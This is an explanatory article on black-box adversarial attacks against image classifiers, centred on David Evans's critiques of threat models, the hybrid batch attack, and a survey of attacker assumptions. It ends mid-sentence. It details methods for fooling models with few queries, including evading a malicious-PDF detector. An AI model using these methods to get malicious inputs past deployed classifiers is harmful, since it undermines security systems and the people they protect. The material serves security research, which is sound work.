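# David Evans on black-box attacks and how to evaluate them

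## Black-box attacks and Evans's case for realistic attackers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, a change to a photograph that few people would notice can lead an image classifier to label a cat as a ship. Most early studies assumed the attacker had a complete copy of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the target model (the model under attack) and see its answers, as a paying customer would.

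David Evans has been on the computer science faculty of the University of Virginia since 1999 and leads its Security Research Group. He titled a 2017 lecture *Adversarial Machine Learning: Are We Playing the Wrong Game?*, and the same doubt recurs throughout his later work on black-box attacks.

### Adversarial examples when the model is open

The usual definition starts from a seed, the unaltered input. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, a survey that Evans co-wrote, put it this way. A model $f$ gives the label $f(x)$ to a seed $x$ whose true label is $c(x)$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ and must keep its size within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$:

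$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label ($f(x+\delta) \ne c(x)$). A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong label $\hat{y}$ that the attacker chose beforehand ($f(x+\delta) = \hat{y}$). The subscript $p$ determines how to measure the size of the change $\delta$. With $L_\infty$, the budget limits the change to any single pixel; with $L_2$, the straight-line distance between the two images; and with $L_0$, the number of altered pixels. A typical $L_\infty$ budget for photographs is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

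An attacker who holds the whole model can treat the search for $\delta$ as an optimization problem. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the true label, and its gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this over and over. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget, moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back inside the budget if the step went too far, and repeats. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $y$ for the true label and $\Pi$ for the pulling back,

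$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

For a targeted attack the attacker steps the other way, lowering the loss for the chosen label.

PGD could in principle get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around sample images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. They trained robust models on the adversarial examples PGD produced, so that the models would learn to resist them. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

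### Two routes into a closed model

A black-box attacker cannot compute the target model's gradient, but can use gradients from other models instead. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or a similar method on local models, to which they have full access, and hopes that the result also fools the target. Each attempt takes one query.

This hope often fails, and how often depends on the attacker's goal. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, reproduced an experiment in which Yanpei Liu and colleagues built untargeted adversarial examples against four image models at once and tried them on a fifth. The fifth model's accuracy fell to between 0 and 6 percent. Targeted examples transfer far less often. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, found that at best 0.2 percent of targeted examples made on a single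 local model fooled the target, and 3.4 percent of those made on several local models. An attacker can try training a local model on the target's own answers to improve these rates, but that takes many queries and has worked poorly against complex targets.

The other route is to send the target many inputs and learn from its answers. If the interface returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient for one pixel by nudging it up, then down, and comparing the two scores. ZOO, an attack by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues, uses this method. A full estimate takes two queries per input value, or 6,144 queries per step for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. On ImageNet, ZOO needs more than two million queries on average for each adversarial example. AutoZOOM, a later version, instead estimates the slope along random directions, which takes two queries per step. Other attackers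 search at random without using gradients. Some attackers must work with interfaces that return only a label, and the 2023 survey classifies attackers partly by what the interface returns.

Query attacks can reach success rates near 100 percent, even in targeted attacks, because the attacker uses the target's responses to correct each attempt. Their drawback, as Suya and colleagues point out in the hybrid-attack paper, is that every query takes time, may carry a service charge and adds to the risk of exposure.

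### The 2018 keynote

On 24 May 2018 Evans gave the keynote at the first Deep Learning and Security Workshop in San Francisco. In the abstract, Evans (2018) said he would argue that the prevailing definitions of adversarial examples were "unlikely to be the right ones". He was criticizing the definition above, which sets a fixed budget for small changes. He named it after Battista Biggio, an early researcher in the field, and counted six workshop papers that relied on it.

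Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, raised three objections, the first being that every model with boundaries has adversarial examples. A classifier that gives more than one label must switch between labels somewhere, and two inputs on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. The existence of adversarial examples therefore does not distinguish a bad model from a good one. Evans added that in an image space of thousands of dimensions, practically every sample lies near a boundary. The objection has less force against success rates measured on natural seeds at a fixed budget, because those rates differ between models. The robust networks of Mądry and colleagues, for example, kept 89 percent accuracy under attack on MNIST and 46 percent on CIFAR-10.

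Evans also called the budget a "very unnatural limit on adversary strength". Someone who wants to slip a malicious file past a detector has no reason to keep it numerically close to the original. The definition also treats all adversarial examples as equally valuable. A success rate counts every seed the attacker turns the same, regardless of the seed or the resulting wrong label, even though an attacker gains a great deal from a malicious program that passes as benign and usually nothing from a benign program that looks malicious.

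His alternative drops distance and keeps whatever matters about the seed. An altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example of $x$ if the model gives it the label $t$ that the attacker wants and its relevant behaviour $\mathcal{B}$ has not changed:

$$f(x') = t \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{B}(x') = \mathcal{B}(x)$$

Evans illustrated this with an attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, which he developed with Weilin Xu and Yanjun Qi. Their program took a malicious PDF and made variants by randomly deleting parts of it, or by inserting or substituting material from harmless files. It then opened each variant in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader on an isolated machine and checked whether the file still made the same malicious network requests. It discarded variants that had lost this behaviour and favoured those that the detector rated most harmless. The same simple insertion was enough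 for 162 of the 500 original files, while others needed long chains of changes. This was a black-box attack, and hiding the detector's score did not stop it, because the search could work with only the verdict of malicious or harmless.

In the keynote, Evans also applied the criticism to his own work. With Xu and Qi he had built a detector called feature squeezing, which compares the model's answer on an image with its answer on a coarser copy, for example one with fewer shades of grey. On MNIST it caught 98.2 percent of adversarial examples with under 4 percent false alarms. Evans then offered a conjecture, which he labelled "vacuous", that for any attack limited to small distances, some squeezer will detect the adversarial examples it produces. Rounding can erase a change that the rules require to be tiny, so a high detection rate may be due as much to the rule as to the defence.

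### Doubts from Google, and the reply

Two months later a group from Google Brain and Princeton raised similar doubts at greater length. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) could not find a convincing example of a real product or service where an attacker would need to make a change that no human could detect. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture, because the viewers want the stream to stay up. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. The group also sorted attackers by their goals, their knowledge and what they may do to the input, ranging from undetectable changes to no restriction.

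In a small experiment, Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the robust network of Mądry and colleagues, the strongest defence for MNIST at the time, which nobody had broken within its budget. They ignored the budget and altered only the background of each image, so the digit stayed easy to see. The network misclassified every altered image. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also worked well, needed no access to the model's weights, and took a median of six queries.

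Defenders of the distance limit do not claim it is realistic. Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper who had spoken at the same workshop as Evans, called it a "toy game" and explained why researchers play it. To score an attack, someone must know the altered image's correct label, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the seed's label still applies and a computer can do the scoring. Evans's alternative is hard to apply to photographs. A sandbox can check whether a PDF still behaves maliciously, but what matters for a photograph is how people perceive it, which no program measures reliably.

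A fixed limit also makes results comparable. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, conceded that such a limit matches real threats poorly but valued it for being well defined, and argued that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, say such limits gave earlier research a consistent framework for comparison. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call robustness to small changes a necessary but not sufficient condition, and observe that work on language models, which has no equivalent limit, has become harder to compare.

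Both sides can be right about defences, because a model that fails the small-change test is not secure but may still be fooled by a crooked line even if it passes. The reply is weaker on black-box attacks. An attacker who can alter the image freely but make only a hundred queries is stronger than the textbook attacker in one respect and far weaker in another, so a failure under the textbook rules is little evidence of what that attacker can achieve.

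### Threat models after the fashion of cryptography

Evans (2019) took up this side of the problem in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a summer-school course in Bertinoro, Italy, in August 2019. He described a threat model as a statement of the attacker's goals, information, possible actions and resources, and took his examples from cryptography. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker wants to learn the key or decrypt some message, and can encrypt any text without seeing how the encryption works. The attacker's computing time may grow only polynomially with the length of the key. Once the threat model is specified, cryptographers can prove that a scheme is secure against that attacker.

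Adversarial machine learning had nothing so exact. Evans called the field "Pre-Shannon", a label he borrowed from Nicholas Carlini. It refers to Claude Shannon, who gave cryptography its first formal theory in the 1940s. In September 2017, Evans showed a table in *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* that listed the field's threat models as "white-box, black-box". Those terms describe what information the attacker has, but not the attacker's goals or resources. By 2019 the entry read "artificially limited adversary".

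Mądry and colleagues had also drawn on cryptography, comparing their gradient-only attacker to one limited to polynomial computing time. But their analogy restricts how the attacker works, whereas Evans wanted to know what the attacker wants and what resources it has. He applied his scheme to the usual black-box experiment, in which the attacker must find one adversarial example for every seed and may send unlimited queries. He put a question mark after "realistic" for that experiment and proposed an attacker who wants many adversarial examples from a pool of seeds and has a limited number of queries. He did not claim to know that such attackers exist, and he conceded on his closing slide that "threat models are unrealistic (but real threats unclear)".

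### The first test: averages and easy seeds

Evans had already described this kind of attacker in 2018, in *Poster: Adversaries Don't Care About Averages*, written with his Virginia colleagues Fnu Suya and Yuan Tian. The paper imagines someone committing insurance fraud with altered medical images, where each successful image brings in money and each query risks detection. This attacker would not care about the average number of queries an attack takes and would simply skip the difficult images. That works only if some seeds need far fewer queries than others and the attacker can tell which ones in advance.

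To find out, they attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images of cats, with "ship" as the target label. They kept the conventional $L_2$ distance limit of 3 and changed only the attacker's goal, so the results stayed comparable with other work. ZOO needed an average of 32,590 queries per seed, and AutoZOOM needed 4,263. Query counts varied widely for both attacks. The median was lower than the mean, and a small share of the images accounted for much of the total.

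AutoZOOM's average query count also comes mostly from failed attacks. The attack stopped at 10,000 queries per seed, and about 180 of the 500 seeds reached that limit without success. Those failures account for more than four-fifths of all the queries AutoZOOM used.

Seeds that needed few queries were easy to find. The researchers ranked the images by the probability that the model already gave to "ship" and attacked the highest first. For an attacker who wanted 50 adversarial examples from the pool of 500, AutoZOOM needed only 3.7 percent as many queries as it did with seeds picked at random. That was 1.5 times as many as a hypothetical attacker would need if they knew beforehand how many queries each seed would take. The researchers called the results "unsurprising" at some level, since an image that already looks a little like a ship to the model needs less change to be classified as one.

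The number of queries an attacker saves by ranking seeds depends heavily on the setting. In his keynote, Evans reported a similar comparison for ZOO, with the label the model considered least likely as the target. Finding 20 adversarial examples with randomly picked seeds took about three times as many queries as with ranked seeds on CIFAR-10 and about 1.6 times as many on MNIST, far below the poster's factor of 27. AutoZOOM's many failures probably explain part of the gap, because an attacker who picks seeds at random keeps spending queries on seeds for which the attack fails.

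The reduction in queries also assumes that the attacker will accept any 50 cat images. Knowing that other images need fewer queries doesn't help an attacker who must get one particular image past the model. For an attacker who can choose, the poster's method predicted which seeds would need few queries using only the target model's scores. The hybrid batch attack also used predictions from local models.

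## Hybrid batch attacks: combining local models with queries and picking easy seeds

Suya published the hybrid batch attack with Evans and two other Virginia colleagues, Tian and Jianfeng Chi, at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2020. The attack uses local models both to give a query attack a better starting point and to decide which seeds to attack first.

### The algorithm

The attack assumes that the target returns a confidence score for every label, and that the attacker already has local models, either downloaded or trained on similar data. It starts from a pool of seeds that the target classifies correctly and repeats five steps:

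1. Choose a seed $x$.
2. Run PGD against all the local models together, using the sum of their losses. The result is a candidate $x'$.
3. Send $x'$ to the target. If the target gives the wrong label that the attacker wants, the seed has cost one query and the attacker moves on.
4. If not, start a query attack from $x'$ and run it until it succeeds or reaches a query limit.
5. Add the images from the query attack, with the labels the target gave them, to the training data of the local models, and retrain those models from time to time.

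In step 4 the attacker still measures the perturbation budget from the original seed. The candidate changes only where the search begins. If the attacker measured the budget from $x'$ instead, the final image could be twice as far from the seed as the rules allow.

Targeted candidates fool the target model more often when they are made on several local models instead of one. On CIFAR-10, Suya and colleagues found that at best 53 percent succeeded with a single local model, compared with more than 63 percent with three together. On MNIST, the figures were 35 and 60 percent.

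The design is based on three hypotheses. Models for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between labels, so the researchers hypothesized that a candidate that fails on the target is still a better starting point than the seed, and that the gradients of local models can steer the query attack. The third hypothesis was that the labels from a query attack can make the local models more like the target, because earlier work had found that images that cross a local model's boundaries are useful for training it to match the target. Only the hypothesis about starting points held up on every dataset.

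### Better starting points

To test it, the researchers attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. They always aimed for a label to which the target gave a very low probability, which makes the attack harder. They ran AutoZOOM and a second query attack, NES, which estimates the gradient from random changes to the image and feeds the estimate into PGD. Each attack ran once from the seeds and once from the candidates. The table shows the total number of queries, including those from failed attacks, divided by the number of adversarial examples found.

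| Dataset | Query attack | Queries per example, from seeds | Queries per example, from candidates | Success rate, seeds → candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 | 91.3% → 98.9% |
| MNIST | NES | 3,284 | 1,000 | 77.5% → 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 | 92.9% → 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 1,091 | 340 | 98.8% → 99.8% |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 | 95.4% → 98.0% |
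| ImageNet | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 | 100% → 100% |

Part of the reduction in queries comes from direct transfers, which take one query each and account for about 63 percent of the seeds on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the remaining seeds, starting from the candidates that failed to transfer reduced AutoZOOM's queries per example from 3,248 to 770 on MNIST and from 2,143 to 781 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, few candidates transferred directly, so nearly all of the reduction came from better starting points.

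According to the paper's figures, starting from candidates reduced the queries needed to attack a normal ImageNet model by 32 percent for AutoZOOM and 23 percent for NES, although the text claims a reduction of at least one third for every attack. The choice of query attack mattered more than the starting point, since NES from plain seeds needed far fewer queries than AutoZOOM from candidates. The stated limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet seed can't be right, because NES succeeded on every seed with an average of 18,797 queries.

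These query counts were low for their time, but later attacks need far fewer. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes a targeted attack on ImageNet models that averaged as few as three queries per image, with a success rate above 90 percent. The attack uses the target's outputs to adjust each local model's weight in the joint loss. It therefore searches over only one number per local model, whereas AutoZOOM and NES search over many thousands of pixel values. The two papers used different test conditions, so the ratio between their query counts is only a rough guide to progress.

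The idea of starting from a local candidate has held up better than the reported numbers. In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues list it as "warm starting" and reuse it in an attack called Hybrid-Square.

### Retraining on the target's answers

A query attack produces many images labelled by the target model. Suya and colleagues dropped the random probes and kept the images produced by steps along the estimated gradient, which move towards the target's decision boundary. They retrained the local models with these images after every 50 seeds for MNIST and every 100 for CIFAR-10. They didn't try this on ImageNet because it required too much computation.

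Retraining helped on MNIST. AutoZOOM's average fell from 282 to 194 queries per example, and the share of candidates that transferred directly, measured on fresh images, rose from 60.6 to 74.7 percent. Retraining hurt on CIFAR-10, where AutoZOOM's average rose from 276 to 459 queries and the transfer rate fell from 65.6 to 19.7 percent. NES showed the same pattern on both datasets.

Suya and colleagues wrote that they did not clearly understand the CIFAR-10 failure. They suspected that the images from one query attack are too similar to a single seed to make good training data, and they cited evidence that MNIST models learn well from unusual images while CIFAR-10 models learn better from typical ones. They suggested mixing in ordinary images or leaving some local models unchanged, but tested neither. Their 2023 survey lists several other attacks that fine-tune local models on the target's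 labels and credits this approach with large gains in transfer, so the CIFAR-10 result is probably stronger evidence against their version of fine-tuning than against fine-tuning in general.

### Gradients from local models

The hypothesis about gradients failed its first test. The researchers ran PGD on local models, saved the intermediate images, and compared the local and target models' gradients at each one. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles, was close to 0 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Yanpei Liu and colleagues had found the same on ImageNet. The Virginia group concluded that simply combining the two gradients would not work, but left open whether a cleverer method could use them.

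Two years later, *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) showed that a simple method was enough, at least for untargeted attacks. The algorithm takes the gradient of a local model at the current image, moves the image a fixed distance in that direction, and queries the target to check whether its loss has risen. If it hasn't, the algorithm tries the opposite direction, and then the other local models. When no local gradient works, it tries random combinations of the local model's gradients for the different labels until one raises the loss, and then returns to the ordinary gradient. With a single local model, the attack fooled the target on 99.9 percent of 2,000 ImageNet images, with a median of six queries.

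The fallback is essential when the attacker has only one local model. Without it, the success rate against the same target fell to 58.6 percent with one local model but stayed at 98.7 percent with four. This is compatible with nearly perpendicular gradients, because a small enough step raises the target's loss whenever the cosine between them is even slightly above zero, and the attacker uses a query to check each step.

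### Why robust targets resisted

The better starting points made little difference against robust models at first. Suya and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on Mądry and colleagues' robust networks, again using candidates from normal local models. On CIFAR-10, these candidates reduced AutoZOOM's queries per example from 2,632 to 2,532, or by 3.8 percent. On MNIST, AutoZOOM found adversarial examples for only 7.5 percent of the seeds, using about 50,000 queries each, regardless of the starting point.

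The researchers' explanation draws on earlier work showing that robust image models rely on the main features of an object, while normal models also rely on faint, noisy patterns. PGD can fool a normal model by changing those patterns, but the changes have little effect on a robust model, so the candidate is hardly closer to the robust model's boundary than the seed was.

If this is right, candidates made on robust local models should work better against a robust target, and they did. Replacing the three normal local models with two robust ones raised direct transfers to the robust CIFAR-10 target from 10.1 to 40.7 percent. The share of queries saved rose from 3.8 to 20.5 percent for AutoZOOM and from 0.7 to 32.1 percent for NES. Against a normal target, the robust local models did worse, cutting direct transfers from 63.6 to 18.4 percent.

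An attacker therefore needs to know, or guess, how the target's owner trained it. The researchers tried all 31 combinations of their five local models and found none that worked against both normal and robust targets. With all five, 63.5 percent of candidates transferred to the normal target but only 9.5 percent to the robust one, probably because PGD can change the joint loss most easily by fooling the normal models. The researchers suggested that an attacker could test several sets of models on the first few seeds and keep the best.

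### Two phases for a pool of seeds

In the experiments so far, the attacker had to attack every seed. A batch attacker will accept adversarial examples from any of the seeds, so the order of attack matters. After the direct transfers on CIFAR-10, NES needed an average of 51 queries per seed for the tenth of the remaining seeds that required the fewest, compared with 933 for all the remaining seeds. On ImageNet, the figures were 1,522 and 14,828. The lower figures are for an attacker who knows in advance how many queries each seed needs, but a real attacker has to predict this.

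The two-phase strategy makes the first prediction without any queries. The attacker runs PGD on the local models for every seed and ranks the seeds by how many local models their candidates fool, from most to fewest. Ties are broken in favor of seeds that took fewer PGD steps, on the assumption that a seed that is easy to attack locally is also vulnerable on the target. The attacker then sends each candidate to the target once, in that order, and collects the direct transfers.

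If these are too few, the second phase runs query attacks on the seeds that are left. The attacker now has better information, because the target returned its scores for every failed candidate. Write $p_i(x')$ for the probability that the target gives to label $i$ on the candidate $x'$, and $t$ for the label that the attacker wants. The loss is

$$\ell(x', t) = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{i \ne t} \log p_i(x') - \log p_t(x')\Big)$$

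The loss measures how far the wanted label scores below the highest-scoring other label, and it is zero once the wanted label scores highest. Suppose the target model gives one candidate 80 percent for "cat" and 10 percent for "ship", and gives another 50 and 30 percent. If the attacker wants "ship", the losses are about 2.1 and 0.5, so the attacker tries the second candidate first. For an untargeted attack, the formula compares the true label with the highest-scoring other label instead.

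The target's loss was a much better predictor of how many queries a seed would need than the number of local PGD steps. On the robust CIFAR-10 model with normal local models, the first phase found about 101 adversarial examples among 1,000 seeds. To find ten more, AutoZOOM needed 1,248 queries with the seeds sorted by the target's loss, 3,465 with the seeds sorted by PGD steps, and 26,336 in random order. The 1,248 figure appears to include the first phase's 1,000 queries, since finding another ten examples took only 312 more.

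### Where the saving comes from

The paper mainly compares the two-phase attacker with one who picks seeds at random and runs the full hybrid attack on each before starting the next. Against the robust CIFAR-10 model, the random-order attacker needed 24,054 queries to find ten adversarial examples, while the two-phase attacker needed 20.4. But the attackers differ in more than seed order, because the two-phase attacker also tries every candidate once before running any query attack. A separate experiment with the same target and local models measures how many queries it takes to try the candidates once each in random order.

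| Examples wanted from 1,000 seeds | Full attack on each seed, random order | Each candidate tried once, random order | Each candidate tried once, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24,054 | 100.8 | 20.4 |
| 20 | 49,372 | 199.6 | 54.2 |
| 50 | 125,327 | 496.6 | 218.2 |

For ten examples, trying the candidates first reduces the number of queries by a factor of about 240, and sorting them reduces it by a further factor of five. More than 99 percent of the queries saved come from trying the candidates first, which doesn't require predicting which seeds are easy. About one candidate in ten transfers, so roughly a hundred tries in any order will produce ten successes, whereas the attacker in the first column may use 4,000 queries on a seed and still fail. Sorting also helps less when the attacker wants more examples, reducing queries by a factor of only 2.3 for 50.

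ImageNet points the same way. The first adversarial example took the two-phase attacker 28 queries, against 15,046 for full attacks in random order. Suya and colleagues give no figure for unsorted tries here, but a short calculation supplies one. About three of the 100 candidates transferred directly. If three of 100 candidates work and the attacker tries them in random order, the first success comes on average at try number

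$$\frac{100+1}{3+1} \approx 25$$

So sorting saved no queries on the first example. It may have helped a little on the second, which took 38.6 queries when about 50 were expected. With only three transfers in the pool, chance could explain both differences.

Sorting matters more on ImageNet when an attacker wants more examples than direct transfer can supply. The two-phase attacker needed an average of 18,351 queries to find five examples, though the number varied widely between runs. An attacker who tried all 100 candidates and then ran AutoZOOM on the rest in random order would need two more successes at about 31,000 queries each, or about 62,000 in all. By this estimate, sorting by the target's loss saves about 70 percent of the queries.

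### When the savings disappear

All of this depends on the seeds being "of equal value to the adversary", as *USENIX Security 2020*, the group's web summary of the paper, states. If an attacker needs one particular ImageNet photograph misclassified, its candidate has about a 3 percent chance of transferring. If it fails, the attacker needs an average of about 15,000 queries with NES or 31,000 with AutoZOOM. This attacker still benefits from a better starting point, but not from ordering the seeds. The condition also keeps one of the assumptions Evans criticized in 2018, that every adversarial example is worth the same.

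Better attacks also reduce the benefit of picking easy seeds. If the average seed takes only three queries, as in the 2022 attack on ImageNet models, an attacker gains little by looking for easier ones.

Without good local models, the attacker loses both the direct transfers and the better starting points, and can only sort the unaltered seeds by the target's loss, much as in the 2018 poster. This still worked well against the robust CIFAR-10 model, where finding ten adversarial examples took 1,070 queries instead of 25,005. On ImageNet, finding the first example took 32,490 queries, more than the 22,178 needed in random order, although sorting did save queries for five examples or more. Suya and colleagues suspected that ImageNet models fit natural photographs so closely that the loss on an unaltered photograph poorly predicts how many queries an attack on it will need.

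The local models in these experiments were also unusually well matched to their targets, since both were trained on the same public datasets. The owner of a commercial service may have trained its model on private data. If so, fewer candidates might transfer. Lord and colleagues, whose attack also needs both confidence scores and local models, say it is controversial whether a real attacker would have both, and they don't take a side.

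## What the attacker knows: the 2024 survey and its fairer comparisons

The hybrid attack relied on a target that returned every confidence score and on local models trained on the same public data as the target. Many attackers lack these resources. Other black-box attacks assume more or less, yet papers often compare them. Suya and Anshuman Suri, with Evans and three others, classified these assumptions in a survey that Suri presented in 2024 at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

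Suya and colleagues searched the main security, machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2014 to 2023 for the keywords "transfer", "attack", "black-box" and "query". They then followed citations in both directions, including preprints, and found 164 attacks, 102 of them from major conferences. Two earlier surveys had grouped black-box attacks by method and compared their reported results, even though those results came from incompatible test conditions. Suya and colleagues instead grouped the attacks by threat model and reran some of them under equal conditions. They covered only image classifiers, which they concede are not a security-critical application.

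### Four dimensions

The survey first classifies attackers by whether they can query the target before submitting the final input. Someone who sends malware to a victim usually can't try it on the victim's detector first. Other attackers can query, though often under a rate limit. An attacker who has the target on their own hardware, inside a secure enclave (a protected area that hides the model's parameters), can send as many queries as they like.

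For attackers who can query, the next dimension is what the interface returns. A face-recognition tool may return only "match" or "mismatch", while a top-k interface returns scores for the k most likely labels. Google's Cloud Vision service chooses among tens of thousands of labels, and ordinary customers would have little use for a score for every one. An interface is more likely to return all the scores when there are few labels.

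The other two dimensions are the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. Quality depends on whether the data has no, partial or complete overlap with the target's training data, in the images or in the labels. Overlap in the images counts as complete if they come from the same distribution, even if the images themselves differ. Quantity is sufficient if the attacker can train a decent model on the data. Suya and colleagues don't set a minimum number of images, but they suggest that an attacker could consider the data sufficient if a local classifier trained on it comes within a chosen margin of the target's accuracy.

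Many attackers download a pretrained model instead of training one. Suya and colleagues count the quantity of such an attacker's data as zero, but judge its quality by the data used to train the downloaded model. An attacker who uses one ImageNet classifier against another therefore has perfectly matched but "insufficient" data. The 2020 hybrid attack belongs in this category. The rule captures the advantage of matched training data, but "insufficient" understates this attacker's strength, because the attacker already has a good local model, which is the main benefit plentiful data would have provided.

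Sorting attacks by data quality separates cases that *BlackboxBench* (2023), a library and benchmark of black-box attacks, groups together. *BlackboxBench* divides attacks into query attacks that use labels, query attacks that use scores, and transfer attacks. It defines transfer attacks as requiring only that the local model and the target "solve the same tasks". Two classifiers can meet that condition whether they were trained on the same photographs or on unrelated ones, but the survey cites evidence that attacks succeed much less often without a large overlap between the training sets.

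### Where no attacks exist

The four dimensions produce 24 combinations. The table condenses the survey's own chart of which ones have published attacks.

| Overlap with target's data | Quantity of data | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Insufficient | studied | studied | one attack | studied |
| None | Sufficient | none | none | none | none |
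| Partial | Insufficient | studied | none | none | one attack |
| Partial | Sufficient | none | none | none | none |
| Complete | Insufficient | studied | studied | none | studied |
| Complete | Sufficient | studied | studied | none | studied |

Half of the combinations have no attacks, including all eight in which the attacker has plenty of data that matches the target's only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because an attacker can collect many roughly similar images from the internet but can rarely sample from the target's private training data. Someone attacking a medical image classifier, for example, might have all of ImageNet but no medical scans. The top row looks well covered partly because Suya and colleagues chose to include attacks that use no data in it.

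The top-k column has a single entry, a version of NES that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published in 2018. This surprised Suya and colleagues, who think attackers on deployed classifiers will most likely get top-k scores. They support this with examples rather than a count of services. One example is the company Clarifai, whose models return scores for at most 200 labels. A model with fewer than 200 labels would return all its scores under that limit, so some top-k interfaces are in effect full-score interfaces.

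### When only the top score is visible

The gap might exist only because nobody had bothered to adapt a good attack. To find out, Suya and colleagues adapted one themselves.

Untargeted attacks need little adaptation. Most score-based attacks use only the score of the true label, which stays at the top until the attack succeeds. In a targeted attack, the label the attacker wants is usually missing from the visible scores at first, so the attacker can't tell whether a change has helped. The top-k version of NES avoids this problem by searching in the opposite direction. To make a cat pass as a ship, it starts from a real picture of a ship and gradually moves it towards the picture of the cat, keeping "ship" among the visible labels. It succeeds once the picture is within the perturbation budget of the original cat picture.

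The researchers applied the same idea to the Square Attack, which changes randomly placed square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help. It was then among the strongest attacks for an attacker who sees all the scores. NES uses a fixed threshold on the loss to decide when to move closer to the seed. That rule made the Square Attack worse, so the researchers replaced it with a threshold that started at 1 and halved whenever ten iterations in a row failed to find a useful change at the smaller distance.

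They then ran targeted attacks with only the top score visible and a limit of 100,000 queries. The adapted Square Attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew, but it mostly lost to SignFlip, an attack that uses only the label.

An attacker who sees a score can always ignore it and run SignFlip. If $S^*$ is the success rate of the best possible attack for each type of interface, with the same targets and the same number of queries, then

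$$S^*_{\text{label}} \;\le\; S^*_{\text{top-}k} \;\le\; S^*_{\text{all}}$$

When a top-k attack does worse than a label-only attack, the cause is therefore the method's poor use of the information it receives, not a limit of the interface. This is why Suya and colleagues call the gap a technical one as well as a gap in knowledge.

The possible gain is large. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20 percent of the time, while attacks that used all the scores succeeded almost every time. The adapted Square Attack succeeded more than 30 percent of the time, but its limit was ten times higher, so its result isn't comparable with the others. The researchers also considered adding the score to a label-only attack, but their preliminary experiments suggested that this would not be easy.

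The survey's abstract describes the adapted attack as a new state of the art for top-k scores, which is true only among attacks designed for top-k scores. By the researchers' own reasoning, it should also have to outperform SignFlip, because anyone with a top-k interface can use SignFlip. The experiment also tested the hardest version of the problem, in which the attacker sees only one score. An attacker who sees 200 scores may find the wanted label among them from the start, and could then use methods that don't work with a single score.

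### Giving every attack the same local models

SignFlip did well with less information than its rivals. Comparisons can also mislead in the new attack's favor, when it uses resources that the older attack lacks. Suya and colleagues give the example of ODS-RGF, which Yusuke Tashiro and colleagues introduced in *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020).

RGF, like AutoZOOM, estimates the target's gradient along random directions, most of which hardly affect the scores and so waste queries. ODS uses a local model to pick better ones. If $g(x)$ is the list of the local model's outputs and $w$ a list of random weights, one for each label, the direction is

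$$v = \frac{\nabla_x\, w^{\top} g(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x\, w^{\top} g(x) \rVert_2}$$

Each new set of weights gives a direction that shifts the local model's outputs differently. Tashiro and colleagues found that these varied shifts carry over to the target, and Lord and colleagues later used the same technique as the fallback in their attack.

ODS-RGF needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, but it had four local models and the Square Attack had none. Suya and colleagues therefore built Hybrid-Square, which an attacker with the same four models could have used. It follows the 2020 hybrid attack, which predates ODS-RGF, and runs the Square Attack only on the seeds whose local candidates fail to transfer.

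| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

The result overturns the claim that ODS-RGF was the best attack for someone with these resources. An older attack with a simple first step needed less than a tenth as many queries. It doesn't show that ODS directions are useless, because ODS-RGF didn't get the same first step. A rough calculation suggests how much that could matter. Suppose that the seeds whose candidates fail are no harder than average for the Square Attack, and that a share $r$ of the candidates fail. Then

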